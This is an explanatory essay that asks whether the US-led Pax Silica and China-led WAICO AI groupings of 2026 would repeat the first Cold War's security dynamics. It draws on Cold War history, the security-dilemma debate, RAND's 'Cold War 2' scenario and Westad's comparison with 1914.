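# Would a US-led and a China-led AI bloc repeat the security dynamics of the first Cold War?

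## The first Cold War and the two AI groupings of 2026

The First Cold War was the rivalry between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, which historians usually date from 1947 to 1991. In late 2026 many observers see a second one forming between the United States and China, with artificial intelligence (AI) in the role nuclear weapons once had. Each has gathered a group of countries around it. The American group works on the supply chains behind AI, while the Chinese group works on cooperation and common rules. The first rivalry brought arms races, long wars in poor countries and several crises that could have ended in nuclear war, but the two superpowers never went to war with each other. Anyone who predicts a repeat therefore needs to say which part they expect.

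### The rivalry of 1947 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany as allies, then disagreed about Europe's future. Soviet troops occupied the east of the continent, and by 1948 communist parties governed most of it. In 1947 President Harry Truman promised support to governments resisting communism, and his administration offered Europe reconstruction money under the Marshall Plan. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, kept the eastern countries out of the plan, and in 1948 he began a blockade of West Berlin, which failed after almost a year. The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO, a military alliance, in 1949. The Soviet Union formed its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact, in 1955, and the border between the two alliances ran through Germany. China, communist from 1949, began as a Soviet ally, broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and moved closer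 to the United States from 1972.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and by the early 1960s both had missiles that could carry them to the other's cities in about half an hour. The worst crises came in the same period: Korea in 1950, Berlin more than once, and Cuba in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had stationed nuclear missiles there within reach of the American mainland.

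The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments into talking. In 1963 they opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The easing of tensions known as détente peaked in 1972, when they signed the first agreements to limit long-range missiles and the defences against them. Détente weakened over the rest of the decade and ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The early 1980s were tense again. Then Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, agreed with President Ronald Reagan to scrap a whole class of missiles. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in December 1991 the Soviet Union itself broke up.

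The superpowers never fought a declared war on each other during the Cold War, although Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea and both governments kept quiet about it. The word "cold" suits Europe much better than the rest of the world. Wars in which one or both superpowers armed, funded or fought alongside a local side killed millions of people in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan, Angola and elsewhere, so a comparison that covers only the peace between Washington and Moscow leaves out most of the deaths.

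### Compute, models and the two groupings

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer gradually adjusts these numbers as it processes text, images and other data. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take so much compute to train that few companies can do it, and nearly all of those are American or Chinese. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to their models, while others publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

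AI therefore depends on chips, which are hard to move, and software, which is very easy to move. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, focused on the software. It argued that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship, so the world should expect many races among many countries instead of one military race between two. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, where chips matter so much. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, considers both parts. It argues that heavy compute needs tend to concentrate development in a few hands, while weights will probably spread if their owners choose to release them.

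Pax Silica, the American-led initiative, deals mainly with the parts of AI that are hard to move. Its members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and want to depend less on vulnerable suppliers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a technology-policy institute, lists seven countries as signing its declaration in December 2025 and a total of 25 by August 2026. In November, ten governments, including India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

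China's counterpart is a formal international organisation with a founding treaty and a headquarters. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members. A later Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), says that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that its foreign ministry still referred to the work of setting up the organisation.

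Pax Silica and WAICO are both AI groupings, meaning loose sets of states that have joined an American or a Chinese initiative. A bloc is a tighter group, whose members would lose a lot by abandoning their commitments to one leading power. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were blocs, but it is not obvious that either AI grouping is one.

### From a magazine headline to a RAND scenario

The phrase "AI Cold War" goes back to October 2018, when Nicholas Thompson, then editor of *Wired*, and Ian Bremmer, head of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published an article in the magazine titled "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". In January of that year, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) had listed a "global tech cold war" as *Risk 3* among Eurasia Group's risks for the year. Thompson and Bremmer traced the rivalry to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.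 They took seriously the use of AI to strengthen authoritarian rule in China, but they meant their title as a warning. They thought a cold-war strategy would be dangerous for the United States too, and they wanted the two countries to work together on standards for privacy and ethics.

By 2020 people were also using the phrase to argue for an alliance of democracies to stay ahead of China. Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova objected in 2021 that large technology companies, which lobby for lighter regulation, had an interest in spreading the story of a two-sided contest, and that AI ability was less divided between two sides than the story implied.

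Pavel and colleagues defined the idea more precisely in July 2025. They described eight possible futures for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads or several race closely, and in which of four outcomes follows: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, AGI weakens both, or development stops before anyone achieves AGI. The team tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. In "Cold War 2," several actors race and America's adversaries end up better off than they started.

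In it, the United States and China lead the field, and each uses AI in its economy and armed forces. The United States loses its clear edge but keeps rough parity. Both governments court other countries with investment, infrastructure and partnerships, and try to lock them into American or Chinese AGI. Each tries to keep research and resources from the other, but both fail and end up with roughly equivalent systems. Drones, autonomous ships and submarines, and AI tools for cyberattack multiply around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a misjudged encounter could start a shooting war. Neither side dares to slow down, and they have little room to cooperate on safety.

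The "Cold War 2" scenario depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that credible alternatives to American AGI emerge despite American efforts. The second is that compute costs keep AGI so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, which limits the world to two camps. If AGI were cheap, the race would lead instead to the scenario that Pavel and colleagues call "The Wild Frontier", in which small states, companies and criminals also have AGI and both great powers lose ground.

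Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so none of this is a forecast. They also warn that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the work towards technical matters. That may explain why nuclear weapons have no part in "Cold War 2", although they did more than anything else to set the limits of the first Cold War. The scenario includes the race, the courting of third countries and the denial of technology, but on keeping the peace there are only suggestions about openness and unofficial talks between experts.

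### The case for 1914

Odd Arne Westad, a Yale historian of the Cold War, thinks it is the wrong precedent for the present. In *The Coming Storm* (2026), he argues that the decades before the First World War are a closer match. According to The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026), Westad sees the Cold War as an ideological contest between two camps, whereas today the ideological divide is much weaker and more powers matter. In Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, China is the new Germany, the United States the new Britain, and Russia the new Austria-Hungary, a worn-out empire trying to hold on.

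Westad explained these pairings in a podcast, Feinberg, Westad and Patja's *Lawfare Daily* (2026). Germany grew strong partly because of the trading system Britain had built, and Britain began to retreat from that system as others caught up. Westad sees the same retreat in the United States since the early 2000s and considers it at least as important as China's rise. The established powers also failed to work out what place a strong Germany should have in Europe until it was too late. He sees a grievance similar to Germany's in China, where the political elite and ordinary people increasingly agree that the United States is trying to hold their country back. The average Chinese family still earns only a sixth or a seventh of what an American family does, so people there expect much more growth. He thinks serious trouble will start if they conclude that a foreign power will never allow it.

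Westad also fears that today's highly personal style of rule could keep leaders from backing down in a sudden crisis, even when it is in their interest. Several leaders in the summer of 1914 could not bring themselves to back down. Weak crisis communication and rapid technological change add to the danger, according to the summary of another interview, CSIS's *The Growing Risk of Great Power War*.

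The comparison with 1914 fits China's place in the world economy well. China grew rich inside the American-led trading system, while the Soviet Union stood largely outside it. The comparison fits less well on nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear-armed leaders have a reason to back down that the Kaiser lacked, because war could destroy their capitals within an hour. On AI, Domino Theory's *Are the U.S. and China Living in 1914?* criticizes Westad's book for never using the word "chip" or naming TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and for mentioning semiconductors only once, in the part on South Korea. The omission matters because AI has fewer leading powers than diplomacy does. Westad treats India and Russia as great powers, but neither has a company at the AI frontier. World politics may well resemble 1914 while AI competition is closer to the two-sided rivalry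 of the 1950s.

### How to test the analogy

*Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*, a review of Westad's book reposted by Kritik Bakis, quotes a definition of "applied history" as the deliberate use of precedents to clarify present choices. But any two great rivalries will share some features, so a writer who wants a likeness can always find one.

A stricter test is to compare causes. This means tracing how something happened in the first Cold War, working out what each step required, and checking whether those conditions hold now. For example, the usual explanation of the nuclear peace is that each side could still destroy the other after a surprise attack, and both knew it. That required weapons that could survive the attack and an attacker the victim could identify. A lead in AI does not by itself supply either, so an AI race could closely resemble the nuclear race, with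 rivals hurrying to build a powerful technology, but lack what made the nuclear race survivable. The same test can also give reason to expect restraint, because the United States and China both still have nuclear weapons, and these may continue to restrain them whatever happens in AI.

The First Cold War happened only once, so nobody can test whether the alliances would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons, or how much was luck. Westad's comparison with Europe before 1914 is useful even to people who reject it. Europe then also had rival alliances, an arms race and a string of crises, but it went to war. Where the two periods share a mechanism but differ in the result, the difference is a clue to which conditions mattered.

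The security dynamics of the first Cold War can be divided into nine mechanisms. Each depends on its own conditions, so some could return without the others.

| Mechanism | How it worked between 1945 and 1991 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Ideology and fear led each side to count the other's gains as its own losses | Aims that the two sides believe they cannot both achieve |
| Bloc formation | Weaker states joined a superpower for protection, or because its army gave them no choice | Something worth joining for, or coercion, and a high price for leaving |
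| Trade separation | The two economic systems did little business with each other | Rivals who can afford to do without each other's goods |
| Technology denial | Western governments withheld strategic goods from communist countries | Suppliers who act together, and a rival who cannot easily make substitutes |
| Arms racing | Each side's search for safety made the other feel less safe, and both built more | Rivals who react to each other's build-up and can keep pace |
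| Deterrence | The prospect of retaliation made an attack pointless | Forces that survive a first strike |
| Proxy war | The superpowers fought through third countries | Local conflicts, and patrons who want to win them without meeting in battle |
| Crises | Sudden confrontations brought a risk of war by accident or misreading | Disputed places, poor information and little time to decide |
| Agreements | The rivals limited some weapons and set rules for dangerous encounters | A shared fear, and some way to check that the other side complies |

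## What drives the rivalry: ideology, fear and each side's aims

Two governments can be enemies because their aims are incompatible, or because each fears the other and protects itself in ways that make the fear worse. Diplomats can ease fear considerably by explaining their intentions, letting inspectors in or trading concessions. They can do much less about incompatible aims, so such rivalries tend to last until one side's aims change. Historians still disagree about which kind of conflict the first Cold War was. If it came mainly from communist ideology, much of it may not return, because few people anywhere, including in Beijing, now expect a world revolution. But if fear was the main cause, a similar rivalry could develop, because AI gives both governments many reasons to be afraid.

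### Frightened states or rival systems

Political scientists call a rivalry driven by fear a security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state wants conquest. A state that arms to protect itself usually becomes more able to attack. Its neighbours cannot be sure how it will use the new forces, so they arm too, and the first state takes this as proof that they were hostile all along.

Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), the best-known history of the early Cold War along these lines, argues that American officials' fears were reasonable given what they knew. Before 1950 they worried less about the Soviet army than about poverty and disorder in Western Europe, which might let local communists take power. To feel safe, they built a position so strong that Soviet leaders felt less safe.

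In *We Now Know* (1997), written after the Soviet archives had begun to open, John Lewis Gaddis instead concluded that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ran the Soviet Union. A third group of historians, the revisionists, blame the United States. They think its economy needed open markets everywhere, and that this need would have made the country an enemy of any rival.

Two American documents come up constantly in this argument. The first is the Long Telegram, which George Kennan, a diplomat at the embassy in Moscow, sent in February 1946. He traced Soviet hostility to an old Russian sense of insecurity, which seems to support the fear account. But he also thought that Soviet leaders ruled out any lasting settlement with the United States, and that they responded to force and hardly at all to reason, so nobody could reassure them. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Truman's advisers,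 led by Paul Nitze, wrote in the spring of 1950, was much blunter. It described the Soviet Union as a power with a fanatical faith that meant to rule the world, and called for a large military build-up.

Both documents are weak evidence of what Stalin wanted, because the writers had no access to his papers and Nitze's team was trying to persuade a reluctant president to spend more. They are much better evidence of what American officials believed. An official who accepted NSC-68 would naturally treat a Soviet concession as a trick.

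### What Jervis found

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) reasoned that if fear was the main cause of the Cold War, the archives should show that leaders on both sides thought mostly about defence, regretted the quarrel and welcomed ways to calm it. They should also show that leaders passed up chances to expand unless their safety depended on it. Public behaviour cannot reveal whether fear was the main cause, since a frightened government and a greedy one may do the same hostile thing.

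Stalin does badly on this test. He put pressure on Iran and Turkey, and he authorised the North Korean invasion of the South, which is hard to explain as self-defence. He was cautious where he expected strong resistance, and he approved the invasion only because he was convinced the Americans would not fight. But Jervis doubts that anything short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe would have made him feel secure. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a veteran Soviet diplomat, privately warned an American journalist that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands.

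Stalin's successors had more hope of peace but were no happier with the existing world order. When Nikita Khrushchev met President John Kennedy in Vienna in 1961, Kennedy suggested that their countries conduct their struggle of ideas without affecting each other's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that history would bring communism's triumph, and that conflict was inevitable if Kennedy expected communism to stay within the countries that already had it. Local movements, rarely Soviet leaders, started the revolutions that alarmed Washington, but Moscow felt a duty to help them.

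The Americans had most of what they wanted, and Jervis thinks they would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945, but they did not believe it would stay that way. "One side will gain and the other will decline," State Department planners wrote in 1952, and they wanted to be the side that gained. Fear led Washington to try to reduce Soviet influence wherever it could, which looked just like aggression to Moscow.

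Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. In an ordinary one, two governments that understood each other could settle. In a deep one, both might be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but something besides mistrust prevents a settlement: a shift in power, a new technology, or each side needing too much before it feels safe. Jervis points out that goodwill does not help if each side is secure only with a larger army than the other.

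Jervis concludes that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems, and that even very good diplomacy could not have ended it early. It ended after Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a class struggle. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls how much this conclusion surprised him, coming from one of the main theorists of the security dilemma. When they met, Gavin asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

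Jervis does find an ordinary security dilemma in two parts of the Cold War, though. By the early 1950s the outlines of a tolerable settlement in Europe existed, yet the governments took almost a quarter of a century to formalize it. And from the mid-1960s both sides kept building weapons mainly because they feared falling behind. Better understanding could have made the rivalry cheaper and safer without ending it. Jervis also acknowledges that Soviet documents are vague about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack, so fear may have mattered more than the archives suggest.

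### Does China want converts?

If rival systems were the root cause of the First Cold War, a repeat requires at least one government that wants its system to replace the other's. In *The Ideology Trap*, Jo and Weiss (2026) separate two questions that the usual comparison treats as one. The first is whether a government believes its ideology is right for everyone (universalist) or only for its own country (particularist). The second is whether it promotes that ideology widely abroad or only in selected places. A government can promote its ideology more or less widely without changing its beliefs.

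Jo and Weiss compare the Soviet Union under Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev with China under Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping. Soviet practice changed enough between the two leaders that they see no single Cold War to repeat, and they find that China today differs from the Soviet Union in important ways. The contrast is easy to see in official language. Khrushchev described communism as the future of mankind, while Chinese leaders since Deng have talked about "socialism with Chinese characteristics", a phrase that seems poorly suited to promoting the system abroad.

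China's friendships do not follow ideology very closely either. Thomas Pepinsky, a specialist on Southeast Asia, compared the region's governments in *Avoiding ideological conflict with Beijing*, a China Project podcast with Weiss. He found that a similar ideology does not predict close ties to China. Vietnam is also ruled by a communist party but is among China's warier neighbours.

Much of what Xi says about ideology concerns the Communist Party's survival at home. In a January 2013 speech, he asked party officials why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed, according to the US Institute of Peace's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today’s U.S.-China Rivalry*. A year later he told a law-enforcement conference that Western countries were stepping up a strategy to "westernize and divide us", according to China Leadership Monitor. He has also declared that socialism will inevitably triumph,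 but an Asia Society article attributes such statements partly to insecurity, since most communist states have fallen and the party needs to keep its members loyal.

A government that fears for its legitimacy can still end up in an ideological fight. Sung-Min Cho traced how this happened between 1991 and 2024. American leaders hoped that China would become a democracy, but never made this a central goal of policy. Chinese leaders wanted respect for their model and were not trying to spread it. However, they took American support for democracy as an attempt to overthrow them, and responded by promoting the "China model" more loudly. Americans then saw authoritarianism spreading and pushed back. Cho calls the result an ideological security dilemma. Its cause is closer to fear than to the clash of systems it resembles, so diplomats could in principle ease it.

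In practice, the United States and China may find it hard to judge each other's intentions. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw its actions as preparations for combat.

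### The case for a new cold war

In Foreign Affairs' *The World According to Xi Jinping*, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a China scholar, argues that Marxism-Leninism shapes how Xi sees the world. He thinks Western analysts were too quick to dismiss Chinese communism and stopped looking for its influence after Deng set aside much of the old orthodoxy. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* also criticizes this neglect and points to global goals that Xi has stated in increasingly sweeping terms.

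Their view has support in a report that a leading Chinese think tank published in May 2026, on the morning President Donald Trump landed in Beijing. Garcia (2026) analysed the report in *Lost in Translation*, for the security website War on the Rocks. The report divides US-China competition into three phases: the weaker side absorbs pressure, then builds strength and wears the stronger side down during a stalemate, and finally wins through a counteroffensive. Even a well-connected think tank does not make policy, but countries content with the status quo do not usually describe their future this way.

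Brands and Gaddis, in *The New Cold War*, accept that China is very unlike the Soviet Union. Its leaders studied the Soviet failure obsessively and decided that Gorbachev's great mistake was to allow democracy without prosperity, so they built a consumer economy under one-party rule. Gaddis thought Stalin made a cold war unavoidable, but he and Brands also see cold wars as a normal product of great-power rivalry. As the Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the “New Cold War” Forget the “First Cold War”* sums up their argument, China's differences from the Soviet Union therefore rule out a rerun of the old contest but don't prevent a new one. *Discovering the Dimensions of a New Cold War*, an essay on American strategy, makes the ideological point more directly, naming autocratic China and Russia as the real challenge to the "free world".

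That essay's picture fits the American side less well. The essay itself complains that Trump never talks about the ideological side of the competition and mostly wants a big economic deal with Xi. In *The End of the Second Cold War*, Haiminis and Yeger (2026) go further. They date the start of a second cold war to the Obama administration's turn towards Asia in 2011 and believe it is already over, leaving ordinary competition between great powers.

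Ordinary competition between states may be dangerous enough without ideology. The Strategist's *The ‘regime security dilemma’ in US–China relations* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer as saying that it would hardly matter if China were a democracy, because democracies care about security as much as other states do and regional dominance is the best way to get it. Jervis was unconvinced by a similar theory about the first Cold War, that two superpowers were bound to be enemies because there were only two. He noted that they became so dominant partly by mobilising against each other after the hostility had begun.

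On this evidence, China's ideology matters a great deal inside China and much less outside it. Rudd is probably right that Xi believes in it, but a leader can be a sincere Marxist-Leninist at home and run a nationalist foreign policy. China's foreign aims, above all control of Taiwan, are mostly nationalist. They can still lead to war, but they are limited in a way that world revolution was not.

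It also affects which American policy makes sense. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, said her office was working on a successor to Kennan's containment strategy, this time for China. A critic writing for Good Authority, a political science site, objected that Kennan's logic depended on the Soviet Union being "impervious" to outside influence, whereas international pressure has influenced China before.

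### What each government wants from AI

American officials say they want to lead in AI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and set the goal of unchallenged technological dominance. Two years earlier, under President Joe Biden, the Defense Department published an AI strategy meant to secure "decisive superiority on the battlefield for years to come".

When speaking to foreign audiences, Chinese officials denounce America's "cold war mentality" and talk about cooperation, as in the founding aims of WAICO. At home, however, they say they want China to lead, as in the 2017 plan. The armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military lawmakers and experts describe AI as "a focal point in major power competition".

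Neither side's aims have much to do with Marxism, but they still conflict, because two countries cannot both be first, even though both can be rich or safe. A government that feels secure only with a clear lead in AI is like Jervis's state that needs a larger army than its rival, and better communication will not solve its problem. AI could therefore produce a deep security dilemma without the clash of social systems that underlay the one in the first Cold War.

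Much then depends on whether the two countries are racing towards the same thing. In Silicon Valley the declared goal is AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four readings of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and finds some truth in each. It calls the overall picture a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. China's State Council has so far set its most concrete targets for AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030.

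If that is right, the American belief that both countries are racing to AGI is partly mistaken, and talks can correct that kind of mistake. But CNAS also advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. These precautions address a danger that may not arise, and a planner in Beijing who read them would have a new reason to take AGI seriously.

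### Who promotes the "AI Cold War"

Some critics suspect that talk of an AI cold war helps to bring one about. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, St Antony’s International Review, 2025) reviewed 62 academic publications that used the term, along with major policy documents. It distinguishes talk of an AI "race" or "competition", which need not involve an enemy, from talk of a cold war, which presents the other country as a military threat and makes exceptional measures seem reasonable.

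In the United States, critics such as Bryson and Malikova mostly point to large technology companies and defence contractors as promoters of the rivalry, since these firms can use a threat from China to ask for public money and lighter regulation. The usual example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired the national commission whose 2021 report argued for competing with China. Some observers note that he was pursuing investments in Chinese AI at the same time. In China, the state promotes the rivalry to mobilise local governments, companies and researchers. Each side then uses the other's language as evidence for its own. Beijing's constant complaints about a "cold war mentality" probably also help keep the phrase popular.

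The critics also say that the threat is exaggerated, though this argument is less convincing now than it was. According to figures in the review, American AI firms were worth over six times as much as Chinese ones in 2020, and in a later count the United States had 61 notable AI models to China's 15. But in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as some of the leading American ones.

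He and Heeks also report the opposing case, that the same AI systems serve civilian and military purposes, software is much harder to contain than missiles, and both armed forces are spending heavily on AI. Even some writers who dislike the cold-war story accept that it rests partly on "genuine security concerns and important unknowns". Showing who gains from the phrase "cold war" does not settle whether the danger exists.

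It is harder to establish whether the phrase is self-fulfilling. A review of what scholars have argued cannot measure how much the words changed budgets or laws, and the two governments had reasons to compete before *Wired* printed its headline. The clearest harm described in the review is to scientists. The "China Initiative", an American campaign against espionage, left many researchers of Chinese descent afraid, and some considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants. Those who left would have taken their skills with them, in some cases to China.

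## How blocs form and hold together

Rivalry between two powers does not automatically divide other countries into blocs. For two years after Germany's defeat, most European governments expected to deal with both Washington and Moscow. Even Czechoslovakia, which had a communist prime minister, wanted American money. By 1955 most of Europe belonged to one of two armed alliances, and an eastern member that tried to leave risked an invasion. Neither superpower had planned this at the start. At most steps, one side did something it saw as defensive, the other took it as an attack, and both made commitments that were hard to reverse.

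### From aid for Greece to two alliances

In February 1947 Britain, nearly bankrupt, told Washington it could no longer support the governments of Turkey and Greece, where communist rebels were fighting a civil war. Truman asked Congress for a modest $400 million to replace British aid. To persuade its thrifty members, he described a world choosing between two ways of life and promised support to free peoples everywhere. Stalin was giving the Greek rebels little help, and the Soviet press called the speech a cover for American expansion. Truman's promise, known as the Truman Doctrine, had no geographical limit, and later presidents found it hard to explain why some threatened country did not qualify.

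The Marshall Plan followed in June. The offer was open to the Soviet Union in principle, but American planners expected a refusal because participating governments would have to share economic data and plan together, and western Germany would recover too. Stalin was interested enough to send his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Paris with a large team of advisers. Within days, Soviet leaders decided that Washington was building a Western bloc and trying to pull Eastern Europe into it, and Molotov walked out. Czechoslovakia had already agreed to attend the next conference, but cancelled after Stalin called its leaders to Moscow and told them that going would be a hostile act. After that, no government under Soviet influence could take part in both economic systems. Western Europe received about $13 billion over four years, well over $100 billion in today's money.

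In September 1947 Stalin gathered nine communist parties, including the French and Italian ones, into the Cominform, an organisation for keeping them in line. His lieutenant Andrei Zhdanov told them that the world had split into two camps. Strikes spread through France and Italy that autumn, and in February 1948 the Czechoslovak communists seized full power. Moscow saw these moves as a defence against the Marshall Plan, but Americans saw the start of a push westward. Congress, which had been hesitating to fund the plan, approved it within weeks of the Czechoslovak takeover. The Soviet Union set up Comecon, its answer to the plan, in January 1949. Comecon did little at first, but East European planners were already building their industries around Soviet raw materials and Soviet orders, which made those industries hard to redirect.

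Germany was the hardest case. In the first half of 1948 the Western powers decided to turn their occupation zones into a state, and in June they introduced a new currency there. Stalin feared a revived Germany in the enemy camp, so he closed the roads and railways to West Berlin to make them drop the plan or lose the city. The West saw the blockade as a test of its resolve, so it supplied the city by air and sped up the plan. By October 1949 there were two German states, and neither superpower could abandon its German ally without alarming all its other partners.

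West European governments asked for American protection, and the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad later called the result an "empire by invitation". Under the NATO treaty of April 1949, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what help to give. In its first year NATO was little more than this promise. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States sent four more divisions to Europe and put an American general in command of the allied forces. An American president could have reinterpreted the promise fairly quietly, but if he had brought several divisions home, everyone would have seen that the guarantee was over.

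Washington also wanted West German soldiers, which horrified France five years after the German occupation. The argument lasted until 1954. In March 1952, Stalin offered to accept a united, armed and neutral Germany. Western governments took this as a trick to stop rearmament, and historians still disagree about whether he meant it. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and days later the Soviet Union and seven East European states signed the Warsaw Pact. The pact added little military strength at first, since Soviet troops were already in Eastern Europe, but it gave Moscow a new legal basis for keeping them in Hungary and Romania. The old justification had been the occupation of nearby Austria, which was ending.

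### Who got out

The NATO and Warsaw Pact treaties both allowed members to leave after twenty years, but the two alliances treated dissent very differently. In November 1956 Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later, and the government they installed hanged him in 1958. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command and ordered allied troops off French soil. The allies complained and moved NATO's headquarters to Belgium, but France stayed in the treaty and kept its protection.

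Western Europe stayed in the US bloc mainly because it wanted the American security guarantee and, in the early years, American aid. Eastern Europe stayed in the Soviet bloc because of Soviet troops, local communist parties that depended on Moscow, and a lack of other trading partners. These ties were weaker in Yugoslavia. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, had won power largely with his own partisan army, and the country had no Soviet garrison. When Tito pursued his own plans in the Balkans, Stalin had the Yugoslav party expelled from the Cominform in June 1948, and the Eastern bloc countries cut off trade. Yugoslavia survived by turning to the West for food, loans and eventually weapons, while remaining communist.

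China was a far greater loss. Mao Zedong signed a thirty-year alliance with Stalin in February 1950, and thousands of Soviet specialists went to China to help build its factories. In 1957 Moscow even agreed to help China build an atomic bomb. But the friendship had begun to fail after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 and talked of living peacefully with the capitalist world, which Mao considered a betrayal of the revolution. Mao also resented being the junior partner, and in 1958 he took a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet as an attempt to control China's coast. Khrushchev worried that Mao would drag the Soviet Union into a nuclear war over Taiwan.

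In 1959 Khrushchev cancelled Soviet help with China's nuclear weapons program, and in the summer of 1960 he withdrew the Soviet specialists, who took many of their blueprints with them. This hurt China badly but did not bring it back into line with Moscow. China tested its own bomb in 1964, fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and hosted President Nixon in 1972. Historians disagree about whether ideology or wounded pride did more to break the alliance. Either way, a shared ideology and a formal treaty were not enough to hold a large country that could defend itself. Khrushchev also lost leverage by withdrawing the help, because a supplier can keep threatening to withdraw technology only until it does so.

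### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has grown faster than NATO did, partly because its members have promised much less. The State Department counted 25 signatories when Italy joined in July 2026, and *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gave the same figure in late October. The seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Later signatories include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Panama. Taiwan, whose chip factories are among the most important parts of the AI supply chain, attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

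The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, runs to about two pages and commits its signatories to little, using verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The signatories want to coordinate against unfair trade and protect sensitive technology, and they "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for leaving.

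The European Union also signed the Pax Silica declaration, to work "with global partners to advance AI and supply chain security" (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites the broadcaster Euronews. France, again at odds with its allies, reportedly called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

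At a summit in June 2026, Washington presented a separate statement on AI policy that shows where it wants to take the Pax Silica initiative. By August, 35 countries had signed it, according to ITIF. The signatories commit to favouring growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This commitment is closer to a common ideology than anything in the original declaration.

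The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is narrower and more serious. Its only signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes five proposed working groups and a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect, from manufacturing know-how to ports and energy networks. The statement that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all" sounds a little like NATO's mutual-defence clause, but vigilance here means things like keeping technology away from hostile buyers, and no member has promised to fight.

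China has reacted much as the Soviet press did in 1947. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

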